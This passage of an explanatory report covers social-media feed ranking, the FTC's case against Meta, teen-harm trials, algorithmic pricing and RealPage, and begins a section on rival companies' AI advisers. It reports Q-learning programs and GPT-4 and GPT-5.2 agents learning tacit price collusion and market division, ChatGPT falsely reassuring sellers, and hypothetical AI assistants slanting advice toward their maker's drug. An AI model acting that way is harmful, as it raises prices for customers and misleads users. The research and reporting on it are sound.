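| Weight on a like, a comment and a minute | Wedding photo | Cooking video | Political rant |
|---|---|---|---|
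| 1, 1, 0 | **0.43** | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1, 30, 0 | 1.30 | 0.25 | **1.88** |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 | **1.61** | 0.44 |

Each set of weights puts a different post first, although the posts and predictions are the same. Real feeds combine many more predictions, but changing the weights affects the ranking in the same way. The second row resembles what Facebook did in 2018, and the third is closer to what the whole industry did after TikTok arrived.

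### Competing without a price

A free app can attract users with better content, or build habits with features such as autoplay, which starts the next video before the user has decided to watch it. It can also lower its *ad load*, the share of posts that are ads. Because ads annoy users, this is the closest a free app can come to cutting its price.

The two-app model from the first section shows what competition should do to ad load. Replace the delivery apps with two feeds, keep the switching cost at 2, and suppose each ad annoys a user by 0.1 and earns the feed a fixed sum. If feed A shows *a* ads and feed B shows *b*, A's share of users is

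x = 1/2 + 0.1(b − a)/4.

Showing one more ad earns A money from half of all users but drives away 2.5% of all users, each of whom was seeing *a* ads. The gain and the loss balance at *a* = 20, and the same is true for B. A single owner of both feeds would keep adding ads until people gave up on feeds, so competition protects users in this simple model. The result is less clear when people use both apps, as most do, because an advertiser may pay less to reach someone it has already reached on the other app.

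Real users respond to ads much less than the model's users do. The best evidence comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling by Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The ruling draws on thousands of documents from Meta and its rivals. Facebook shows no ads to a small test group, and those users spend only 7% more time on the platform. Meta estimated that halving the ads for young adults would raise their number of sessions by 1%.

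Suppose a feed shows 10 ads an hour for 100 hours, or 1,000 ads. If it halves the ads per hour and users spend 1% more time on it, it shows only 505. When Instagram introduced Reels, its short recommended videos, users who had them spent about 48% more time on the app. With that gain, the feed could show a quarter fewer ads an hour and still show 1,110 in total. A company trying to beat a rival therefore gains more by changing what it recommends than by cutting ads. This makes feeds close to the fixed-price version of the two-app model, in which companies compete through the product.

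These experiments removed ads, so they don't show how people would react to twice as many. The ad load on Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that brought the case, saw this as the equivalent of a monopolist raising its price. Boasberg noted that people were also buying more from the ads they saw, and concluded that better ads had let Meta show more of them without making the app worse overall.

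The two sides also disagreed about why Reels has relatively few ads. The FTC said that Meta faced competition in short video but not in posts from friends. Meta said that it always starts new features with few ads and adds more later. Facebook's new Friends tab shows only friends' posts, so on the FTC's theory it should have been full of ads, but it had none.

### Facebook's change of objective in 2018

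In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would stop concentrating on finding relevant content and try to help people have "more meaningful social interactions". He warned that the change would probably reduce the time people spent on Facebook. A few weeks later, he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day (around two minutes per daily user).

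Facebook turned the new goal into a set of weights, which Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described from internal documents in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth 1 point, a reshare without any text 5, and a substantial comment 30. In the example above, these weights move the political rant to the top because people argue under it.

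Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now brought them more readers. The company later softened the formula for posts about politics and health. According to a 2020 memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it would reduce interaction much. So Facebook kept most of a formula that it knew rewarded quarrels, because interaction, which it had chosen as a proxy for friendship, had become the goal.

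Rivals played a fairly small part in Facebook's case. Its staff worried that people were posting and commenting less and might eventually leave. They also suspected that YouTube was taking people's time, and they got some evidence in October 2018, when YouTube went down for 90 minutes and time on Facebook rose by 7%. An executive wrote that YouTube "cannibalizes us already" and that the outage had confirmed a strongly held belief.

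That email came nine months after the change, though, and was about whether to invest in video. The January decision instead gave up viewing time on the kind of content YouTube was good at, which a company fighting for every minute would probably not have done. Facebook had enough slack to accept less time spent, and the objective it freely chose still had serious side effects. The 2018 change therefore mostly fails the attribution test.

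It didn't bring friends back to the feed for long either. In 2018 people already sent 63 Facebook messages for every post they made, and public posting kept declining. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends.

### Instagram and YouTube respond to TikTok

TikTok became available in the United States later in 2018. Its main feed, the For You page, predicts which video each person will most want to see next, based on what they watch and very little on whom they know. It can fill any slot with any video on the app, whereas a friend-based feed can only show what friends have posted.

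Meta's documents show that young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread. By 2021, Meta estimated that having TikTok reduced users' time on Facebook by 17–26%. One message from May 2020 described TikTok as "a much bigger threat to our entire family of apps". At Zuckerberg's roughly monthly dinners with his senior executives, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had to begin by reporting on TikTok's growth and Instagram's work on Reels.

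Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube brought its own version, Shorts, to the United States in March 2021. The ruling calls both "transparent clones" of TikTok. Reels cost Meta about $4 billion in 2024, mostly to build and run, and its lower ad load reduced revenue at first. TikTok guessed that the switch to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its ad revenue in 2022.

Instagram measured the 48% gain in time by withholding Reels from a control group. Users with Reels also opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri said he could think of nothing else in his 17 years at the company that had come close. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the share of Americans' Instagram time spent on Reels more than tripled, while the share spent on friends' content fell by more than a third, to 7%.

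Some of this would have happened without TikTok. Boasberg also credits faster mobile networks, better recommendation algorithms, a growing reluctance to post in public, and old friend lists full of people users no longer know. A company with no rivals would also have noticed these changes and wanted a format that raised viewing time by half.

But without a rival, Meta would have had less reason to hurry. Instagram users with Reels spent less time on the ordinary feed, which carried more ads, so Reels partly competed with Meta's own product. Facebook had been debating the same problem with video in 2018. The problem matters much less once a rival is taking users' time anyway. Rivalry therefore explains at least the speed of the change and Meta's willingness to lose revenue over it.

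The evidence that competition drove the change is weaker for YouTube, because the ruling contains little about why Google built Shorts. TikTok's internal reports listed YouTube and Instagram as its most important competitors, and YouTube regularly tracked Meta's apps. The timing of Shorts and how closely it copied TikTok suggest that Google built it in response. Shorts was also a smaller change, since YouTube had always recommended videos by strangers.

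### Where people go when an app disappears

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, alleging that it held a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The case depended on whether TikTok and YouTube were real alternatives to Facebook and Instagram. Several apps had gone offline over the years, so the court could see where their users went.

| Event | What people did |
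|---|---|
| YouTube down for 90 minutes, October 2018 | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India bans TikTok, 2020 | Nine months later, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
| Facebook and Instagram down for several hours, October 2021 | Turned most to TikTok, then YouTube |
| TikTok down in the US for half a day, January 2025 | Spent 58–72% more time on Instagram and 10–12% more on Facebook |

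Instagram was growing in many places, so measuring the ban's effect in India requires a comparison. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, built a "synthetic India", an average of other countries weighted to match India's use of the apps before the ban. In synthetic India, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%. In India, time on Instagram rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, so the ban roughly doubled Instagram use (2.5/1.25).

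List also ran an experiment with 6,000 people. For four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour by which they reduced their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut their use by about two-thirds. To see where the time went, he divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of phone time. If someone normally spends 10% of their phone time on YouTube and gives it 10% of the freed time, the ratio is 1, which means YouTube gained only in proportion to its usual use.

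| App | Ratio for people paid to leave Facebook | Ratio for people paid to leave Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The closest substitute for Facebook was another Meta product, and TikTok's arrival doesn't change that. No other app stood out, but in both groups TikTok did at least as well as Snapchat, the rival that the FTC's case relied on.

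The FTC replied with the *cellophane fallacy*, named after an antitrust case about the wrapping material. A monopolist raises its price until customers are about to leave. They then seem to have good alternatives, but they are only reacting to a bad deal. A feed overloaded with ads could look competitive for the same reason. Boasberg answered that this can't explain why people flocked to Meta's apps when TikTok went down, since a bad deal would have kept them away. *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025), published by ITIF, a think tank critical of the FTC's case, cites a study in which advertisers also largely switched to Meta during the shutdown.

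On November 18, 2025, Boasberg ruled for Meta. He put its share of the time people spend on social media at about 30%, or 54% even with YouTube excluded. The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still pressing the court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

The outages are better evidence of rivalry for attention than any chief executive's testimony. They are weaker evidence on the legal question, which was whether one owner of Facebook and Instagram could profitably make them about 5% worse. An outage removes an app completely, and nobody tested a small decline in quality. The ruling also covers only the present. Boasberg acknowledged that social networking may have been a separate market when the FTC sued in 2020, so he did not decide how much competition Facebook faced in 2018.

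### Watching and wanting

Meta's users say in surveys that they want more posts from friends. But when Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content by 20%, the time people spent there hardly changed. Reels increased that time greatly. Boasberg concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want". That conclusion assumes that people want whatever keeps them watching.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter. In February 2023, about 800 users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten or so tweets Twitter's engagement algorithm chose for them and the latest ten or so from accounts they followed. They then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

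Readers judged that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. They found hostility towards the other political side in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's choices made readers feel worse about their political opponents, and readers did not prefer its political tweets to the chronological ones. They did slightly prefer its selection across all subjects, so ranking by engagement was of some use to them.

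Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what readers said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but may have shown people more views they already held, which is a real drawback. People may also give survey answers that flatter them. Still, the study shows that the choice of objective matters even when the available tweets are the same.

It doesn't show that rivals made Twitter choose engagement. Clicks and replies arrive by the billion at no cost, whereas asking people what they value is slow and annoys them. A monopolist that sold ads would have the same reason to use the cheap measure. (AI assistants that learn from users' approval raise a related problem.)

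A person can also want to use an app and wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with college students and real payments. They first asked how much a student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked what it would be worth to the student to have the other students at the university leave the app at the same time.

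In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' 2023 working paper, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Much of an account's value to them is that it keeps them from being the only one left out. The published version also finds that the apps benefit students by the usual measure but leave them worse off once the measure includes harm to non-users.

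Those non-users are third parties, and each new account makes their position a little worse. College students probably feel this more than most adults, so the dollar figures don't apply to the whole population. But the result weakens any argument that infers benefit from hours of use, including Boasberg's.

Competition doesn't easily free people from such a trap. A gentler rival has to attract people one at a time, and the first to switch lose touch with their friends. Removing one app may not help much either, since many TikTok users in India seem to have spent the time on Instagram after the country banned TikTok. A single company that owned every app would profit from the same fear of missing out, so the trap fails the attribution test.

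### The trials over harm to young users

In 2026, American courts began hearing claims by young people and governments that the feeds had harmed teenagers. The complaints concern features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which has no last page. The companies deny designing their apps to addict anyone.

The first case ended on March 25, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

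No second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with all the companies. In late October, Meta settled with two more teenagers as their trial was starting, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, then did the same (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Thousands of other lawsuits are pending.

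The state cases involve far more money. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations, which carried a penalty of $375 million. Meta disagrees with the verdict. In August, the judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Later in August, Meta agreed to pay nearly all the other states up to $18 billion and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the deal too weak.

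Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so the limit still allows heavy use. But it changes the algorithm's objective in a way that new weights can't undo, because minutes above the cap count for nothing in it. The limit applies only to Meta. While TikTok was down in January 2025, American teenagers doubled their time on Instagram, and they could presumably move just as easily in the other direction. Several attorneys general called Meta's conduct part of an "industrywide problem" and urged other platforms to adopt similar protections. If those platforms don't, some of the hours Meta gives up will go to them.

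### Too much rivalry or too little?

The juries didn't have to decide whether a company without rivals would have built the same feeds, but there is a good argument that competition made the feeds worse for teenagers. The outages suggest that teenagers switch between apps more readily than adults do, so making an app slightly more engaging wins more of their time. TikTok described Reels as a way for Meta to win back young adults' time, and Meta accepted lower revenue in pursuing that goal. Companies in the two-app model also push harder for engagement when customers are less attached.

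Others blame too little competition. *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) argues that Facebook had to promise privacy while it competed with MySpace and other networks, and could track people much more widely once those rivals had faded. The FTC made a similar argument about quality. Surveys showed that users' opinion of Meta's apps had fallen over the years, but people kept using them, which the agency took to mean that they had no alternatives. Boasberg found that the survey results mostly followed news coverage of the company. He also accepted that the apps might be even better if Meta had more competition, though nobody had shown it.

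Facebook's 2018 change fits the second view better. The company was dominant, could withstand losing 50 million hours of use a day, and kept a formula that its own researchers had criticized. Publishers and political parties complained but kept posting there because their readers were there. Stronger rivals might have made Facebook act on these complaints, or made it less willing to lose those hours.

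The ages of the teenagers in the second Los Angeles case also suggest that TikTok isn't to blame for everything. One of them, who was 18 in October 2026, said she started using the apps other than YouTube at around 9. That would have been in about 2017, before TikTok reached the United States and three years before Instagram had Reels. Meta's response to TikTok therefore couldn't have caused any harm she suffered in those first years. An app that earns money from each minute of attention has a reason to keep a child using it even without competitors.

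Competition pushed Instagram and Facebook to move sooner towards strangers' videos, which hold people's attention for longer. Figures on time spent can't establish whether that made teenagers' lives worse. India would be a good place to test whether competition with TikTok makes feeds more aggressive. If it does, Instagram's feed should have become less aggressive there after the country banned TikTok in 2020, compared with countries where TikTok remained. But Meta runs much the same apps everywhere, so its engineers may have kept tuning Indian teenagers' feeds to compete with TikTok in other countries.

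## Pricing algorithms: undercutting, and learning not to undercut

Unlike the owners of free social media feeds, online shops, gas stations and landlords can compete by cutting prices, and many of them now let software set their prices. This software can raise prices even when it checks a rival's price every few minutes, either because one shop reprices faster than another or because the programs learn that price cuts are unprofitable. In both cases the cost falls mainly on customers, who usually benefit from competition.

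### A rule that undercuts

The simplest pricing program, called a *repricer*, follows a fixed rule such as "charge $1 less than the cheapest rival, but never less than $10". If two shops use this rule for the same product, each price cut triggers another until both charge $10. Some programs then jump back to a high price and start again.

Fixed pricing rules can also push prices up without limit. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) describes two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book to $23 million in 52 rounds. The book's actual price reached nearly $24 million. A maximum price in either rule would have stopped the increase.

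An undercutting rule can raise prices even when it works as planned. In an example from Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, two shops would normally charge $15 each, but one installs software that instantly sets its price $3 below the other's. The profits below use made-up demand figures that fit the example. Each shop sells 41 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's, and each unit costs the shop $2.

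| Situation | Slower shop | Faster shop |
|---|---|---|
| No software | Charges $15, earns $338 | Charges $15, earns $338 |
| Software on, slower shop stays at $15 | Charges $15, earns $299 | Charges $12, earns $320 |
| Software on, slower shop picks its best price | Charges $20, earns $324 | Charges $17, earns $405 |

The slower shop can't win customers from its rival by cutting its price, because the faster shop will always charge $3 less. The slower shop does best by raising its price to $20, and the faster shop then raises its own to $17. A single owner of both shops would charge $21.50, so the rule raises the average price about halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The shops have made no agreement, and the faster one appears to compete hard because it always undercuts its rival.

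### Fast and slow retailers

Brown and MacKay looked for this pattern in hourly prices for allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

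In MacKay and Brown's model, each firm earns more by repricing faster or slower than its rival than by matching its speed, so differences in speed should last. Firms can also buy speed easily. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, they note that one software company offers reactions within 90 seconds for $249 a month and hourly repricing for $79, so two firms can use the same supplier and reprice at different speeds.

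Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the drug prices and estimated that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with what they would have been if all five had set prices at the same time. The price gaps between retailers are solid evidence, but the 5% estimate depends on the model. The fastest retailers may also charge less for other reasons, such as lower costs.

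### How a program learns from its own prices

A learning program starts with a goal, such as long-run profit, and works out its own pricing rule by trying prices and recording what they earn. One of the simplest methods is *Q-learning*. Suppose shops A and B sell similar items that cost them $5 each, and each shop can charge $10 or $7. The table gives A's daily profit, and B's is the same with the shops' prices swapped.

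| | B charges $10 | B charges $7 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $10 | $100 | $25 |
| A charges $7 | $120 | $70 |

If the shops competed for only one day, A would earn more by charging $7 whatever B charged, and so would B. Both would therefore charge $7 and earn $70 each, although they could have earned $100 each if both had charged the higher price.

A's program keeps a second table, with a row for each combination of yesterday's prices and a column for each price it can charge today. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates all the profit that will follow from that choice, with later profit counting for less. Every day the program does four things:

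1. It finds the row for yesterday's prices.
2. It charges the price with the higher Q-value, except on some days when it picks a price at random to gather information.
3. It records its profit and the price B charged.
4. It updates the entry it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (today's profit + δ × highest Q in tomorrow's row)

The learning rate α sets how much one day's result changes the entry, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.9. Suppose that both programs have come to charge $10 every day, except on the day after only one of them has charged $7, when both charge $7. Their Q-values are then:

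| Yesterday's prices | Q for charging $10 | Q for charging $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both $10 | **1,000** | 993 |
| One $10, one $7 | 898 | **970** |
| Both $7 | **1,000** | 993 |

If A cuts its price to $7, it earns an extra $20 today. Tomorrow both shops charge $7 and A earns $30 less than usual, a loss worth $27 today. The cut therefore costs A $7 overall, the difference between 1,000 and 993 in the first row. Economists call the day of low prices a *punishment*, and the threat of it keeps both prices at $10.

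The programs can learn this without instructions. Suppose A's entry for cutting is still too high, at 1,010, so the program cuts. It earns $120 and moves to the row where the best entry is 970. The new entry is 0.9 × 1,010 + 0.1 × (120 + 0.9 × 970) = 1,008.3. If the other entries stay the same, the entry for cutting falls below 1,000 after nine such cuts, and the program stops cutting.

The punishment works only if the programs have a record of yesterday's prices and give enough weight to tomorrow's profit. If that weight, δ, were below two-thirds, the $20 gain would outweigh the discounted $30 loss, and both programs would cut their prices.

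### What happened after a forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a larger market. Each of two programs could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and remembered both prices from the previous period. Each program's table therefore had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing at random and experimented less and less over time. The researchers ran each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation 1,000 times. They treated a run as finished when neither program's best choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

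They measured the outcome by the *profit gain*,

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 in a competitive market and 1 under a monopoly. It averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to find a profitable cut. They took trained pairs and forced one program to lower its price for a single period. In runs where both had been charging 1.78, with a unit cost of 1, the other program then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first program also kept its price low instead of going straight back to 1.78. In most cases the punishment ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and typically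 reduced long-run profit by 3–4%.

If the cut was small, both programs then charged less than the reduced price, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their usual level. When the discount factor δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and programs without memory also set nearly competitive prices. These results are strong evidence that punishment, rather than poor learning, kept prices high.

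The profit gain was usually highest when the programs experimented widely and changed their estimates slowly, though too much of either reduced it. A program may find early in its search that undercutting raises immediate profit, and can also find the losses that follow if it searches longer. More optimization pressure can therefore make each program better at earning profit and the market less competitive.

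Something similar may happen with people. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research by Han, Huffman and Liu reporting that managers with strong cognitive skills favor keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimate how much they will gain by undercutting.

A single owner of both firms would charge at least as much, so the high prices fail the attribution test. They result from weaker competition between the firms. Adding competitors reduced the profit gain from 85% with two firms to 64% with three, but it was still 56% with four.

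### Would a company wait that long?

With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and the programs would set many bad prices along the way. Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise much earlier and that companies can train programs in a simulation first.

Their own test only partly supports that second answer. When they paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to their old partners. The gain then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, though outside a simulation that could still take months.

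The delay matters least in financial markets, where millions of trades can take place within days or even hours. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators' Q-learning trading bots sustained profits above the competitive level. Other investors would bear the cost. The study is a simulation, so it can't show how often real trading bots sustain such profits.

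Another objection is that the result depends on a particular, rather crude algorithm. Brookings cites work in which collusion disappeared once the programs were told that a lower price wins more sales. On the other hand, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* finds that a learning program can reach fully collusive prices even against a rival that follows a fixed rule. Simple rules can raise prices with up to five sellers, a number at which learning programs alone typically fail to collude. If the products are very similar, though, pairing a learning program with a fixed rule produces cycles of price cuts. The outcome depends heavily on the choice of algorithm, which companies rarely disclose.

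### German gas stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market, German gas stations. The stations' prices are public, so each station's software can track rivals' prices closely. Pricing software that learned from its own results became widely available there in 2017, but no public list shows which stations bought it.

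Clark and Ershov (2023), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explains how two of the researchers inferred which gas stations had adopted pricing software. They looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

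Stations that buy pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidize the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The effect was much larger for stations with competitors nearby than for those without, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without nearby competitors should have gained too.

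In an earlier version of the study, Assad reports that margins in local markets with two stations didn't change when one station adopted a pricing algorithm but rose by 28% when both did. Clark and Ershov later reported that margins in markets with two or three stations were almost 40% higher when all the stations had adopted than when none had. In those markets, adopters became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

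The result for German gas stations also differs from the online drug market, where one fast retailer could be enough to raise everyone's prices. At the gas stations, one adopter in a pair made no difference. Brown and MacKay think the German result reflects either collusion or automatic reactions by both stations. The German study can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether competing stations used the same software supplier. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any fuel brand or software company.

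### Language models as price setters

A language model is already trained, so it avoids the long learning period. Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, each model received recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, wrote notes for the next round and set a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The models could not exchange messages.

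Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. In the first, they repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability, and profits came close to a monopoly's. In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, and the profit gain was about 55%.

When a model with the first instructions competed against one with the second, the second model charged less and earned more. An owner who uses the more cautious instructions therefore risks earning less than a rival who doesn't, which might help keep some markets competitive.

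Fish and colleagues also tested why the models avoided cutting prices. They restarted the runs from early rounds and replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars. The model then set prices higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The effect is modest, and replacing the notes also erased whatever else the model had written. Still, the result suggests that fear of a price war, or at least text expressing that fear, helps keep prices up.

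They repeated the experiment with the first instructions in February 2026 on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The profit gain was about 43%, so the newer model was less collusive than GPT-4 but far from competitive.

Such models can also avoid competing on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also ran first-price auctions. Bidders told that lower bids mean higher profits each kept about 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders told that higher bids win more often. In an ad auction, the platform would lose that revenue.

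These markets are small and simple, and each agent sees every price, so the experiments don't show that real prices have risen. But companies have started to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among them. When they asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no, which could wrongly reassure a seller who asks first. The next sections cover agents that run rival vending machines and can also message each other.

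### Amazon's Project Nessie

In an antitrust suit filed in 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of deliberately using rivals' automatic reactions to its prices. The FTC alleges that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie identified products for which other shops would follow a price increase. Amazon then allegedly raised its price and kept it high once the others had matched it, which the FTC says cost customers more than $1 billion. Amazon says that the FTC mischaracterizes the tool, that it was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company abandoned the project years ago.

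If the allegation is right, Nessie could work without a rival's cooperation, as long as the rival's software was predictable. The shop that followed may have thought it was just matching the market leader. A company with no rivals could have charged high prices without a tool to predict rivals' reactions. The court set the trial for February 2027, so the claim is still untested there.

Smaller sellers on Amazon use repricers too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research by Musolff that found repricing patterns there consistent with tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement.

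### RealPage and shared data

Competing landlords can also get their prices from the same program. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords to help them raise rents together. This differs from two independent bots learning to avoid price cuts, because a shared supplier can connect the competitors.

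Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software could no longer use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and the company could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

A separate case brought by renters ended in 2026, when a federal court approved a settlement of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). It covers people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

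Landlords have also settled with governments. LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Two other landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia a total of $9.3 million, as Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports.

The settlements don't establish how much the software raised rents, if at all. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, acknowledges some evidence that pricing software makes rents more responsive to the market and can lower them in a downturn. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, go further, arguing that sharing occupancy data can intensify competition. In their model, firms that know how full their rivals are compete based on actual occupancy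 instead of an average. Nearly full buildings also have less to gain from collusion, because they have little room for each other's customers. These results are a reason not to treat all data sharing alike, but the model doesn't show how RealPage's clients used its recommendations.

### Laws against shared software and independent bots

Lawmakers have focused on shared software. In 2024, San Francisco and Philadelphia restricted its use for setting rents. In October 2025, New York State banned landlords from using programs that combine several owners' data to recommend rents. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It forbids companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices.

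None of these laws would clearly apply to two retailers that each run their own program and look only at public prices. Clark and Ershov point out that adopting pricing software independently is legal in most countries, because competition law focuses on communication between firms. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But it is unclear what a company should do if it told its program only to make money and the program never contacted a competitor.

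Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities test suspicious algorithms in simulated markets, where they could force a price cut and watch the response. They can't do this with a human manager. A competitive shop also lowers its price when a rival does, so the test would have to show that the program's price cuts serve mainly to make undercutting unprofitable and that it later returns to a high price.

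Brookings considers simpler rules, such as forbidding programs to react to rivals' prices or allowing price changes only once a week. Either rule would have stopped the faster shop from following its rival's price cuts within seconds. But a weekly limit would also prevent shops from responding quickly to a shortage or a fall in costs, and they might charge more all week to cover the risk.

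## When competition makes learning systems serve their users: the formal results

Pricing programs can learn to avoid competing, but in other settings competition forces selfish companies to offer systems that serve users well. Theorists have proved several results about when this happens. The most favorable one holds even if no company is well-intentioned, as long as the companies are biased in different directions and users can tell a useful system from a misleading one.

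### Two drug companies and a doctor

Suppose a doctor must choose between drug A and drug B for each patient. Out of every 100 patients, 60 need A and 40 need B, but the doctor can't tell which drug a given patient needs. The right drug cures the patient, which is worth 1 to the doctor, and the wrong one does nothing. Company A makes drug A, and company B makes drug B. Each offers an AI assistant that can work out which drug a patient needs. Each company also values a cure at 1, but it earns an extra 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug.

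The companies decide in advance what their assistants will tell the doctor about each kind of patient. The doctor knows how both assistants behave and makes the best use of their advice. The table gives the average value per patient.

| What the doctor learns | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| B's slanted advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Which drug each patient needs | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

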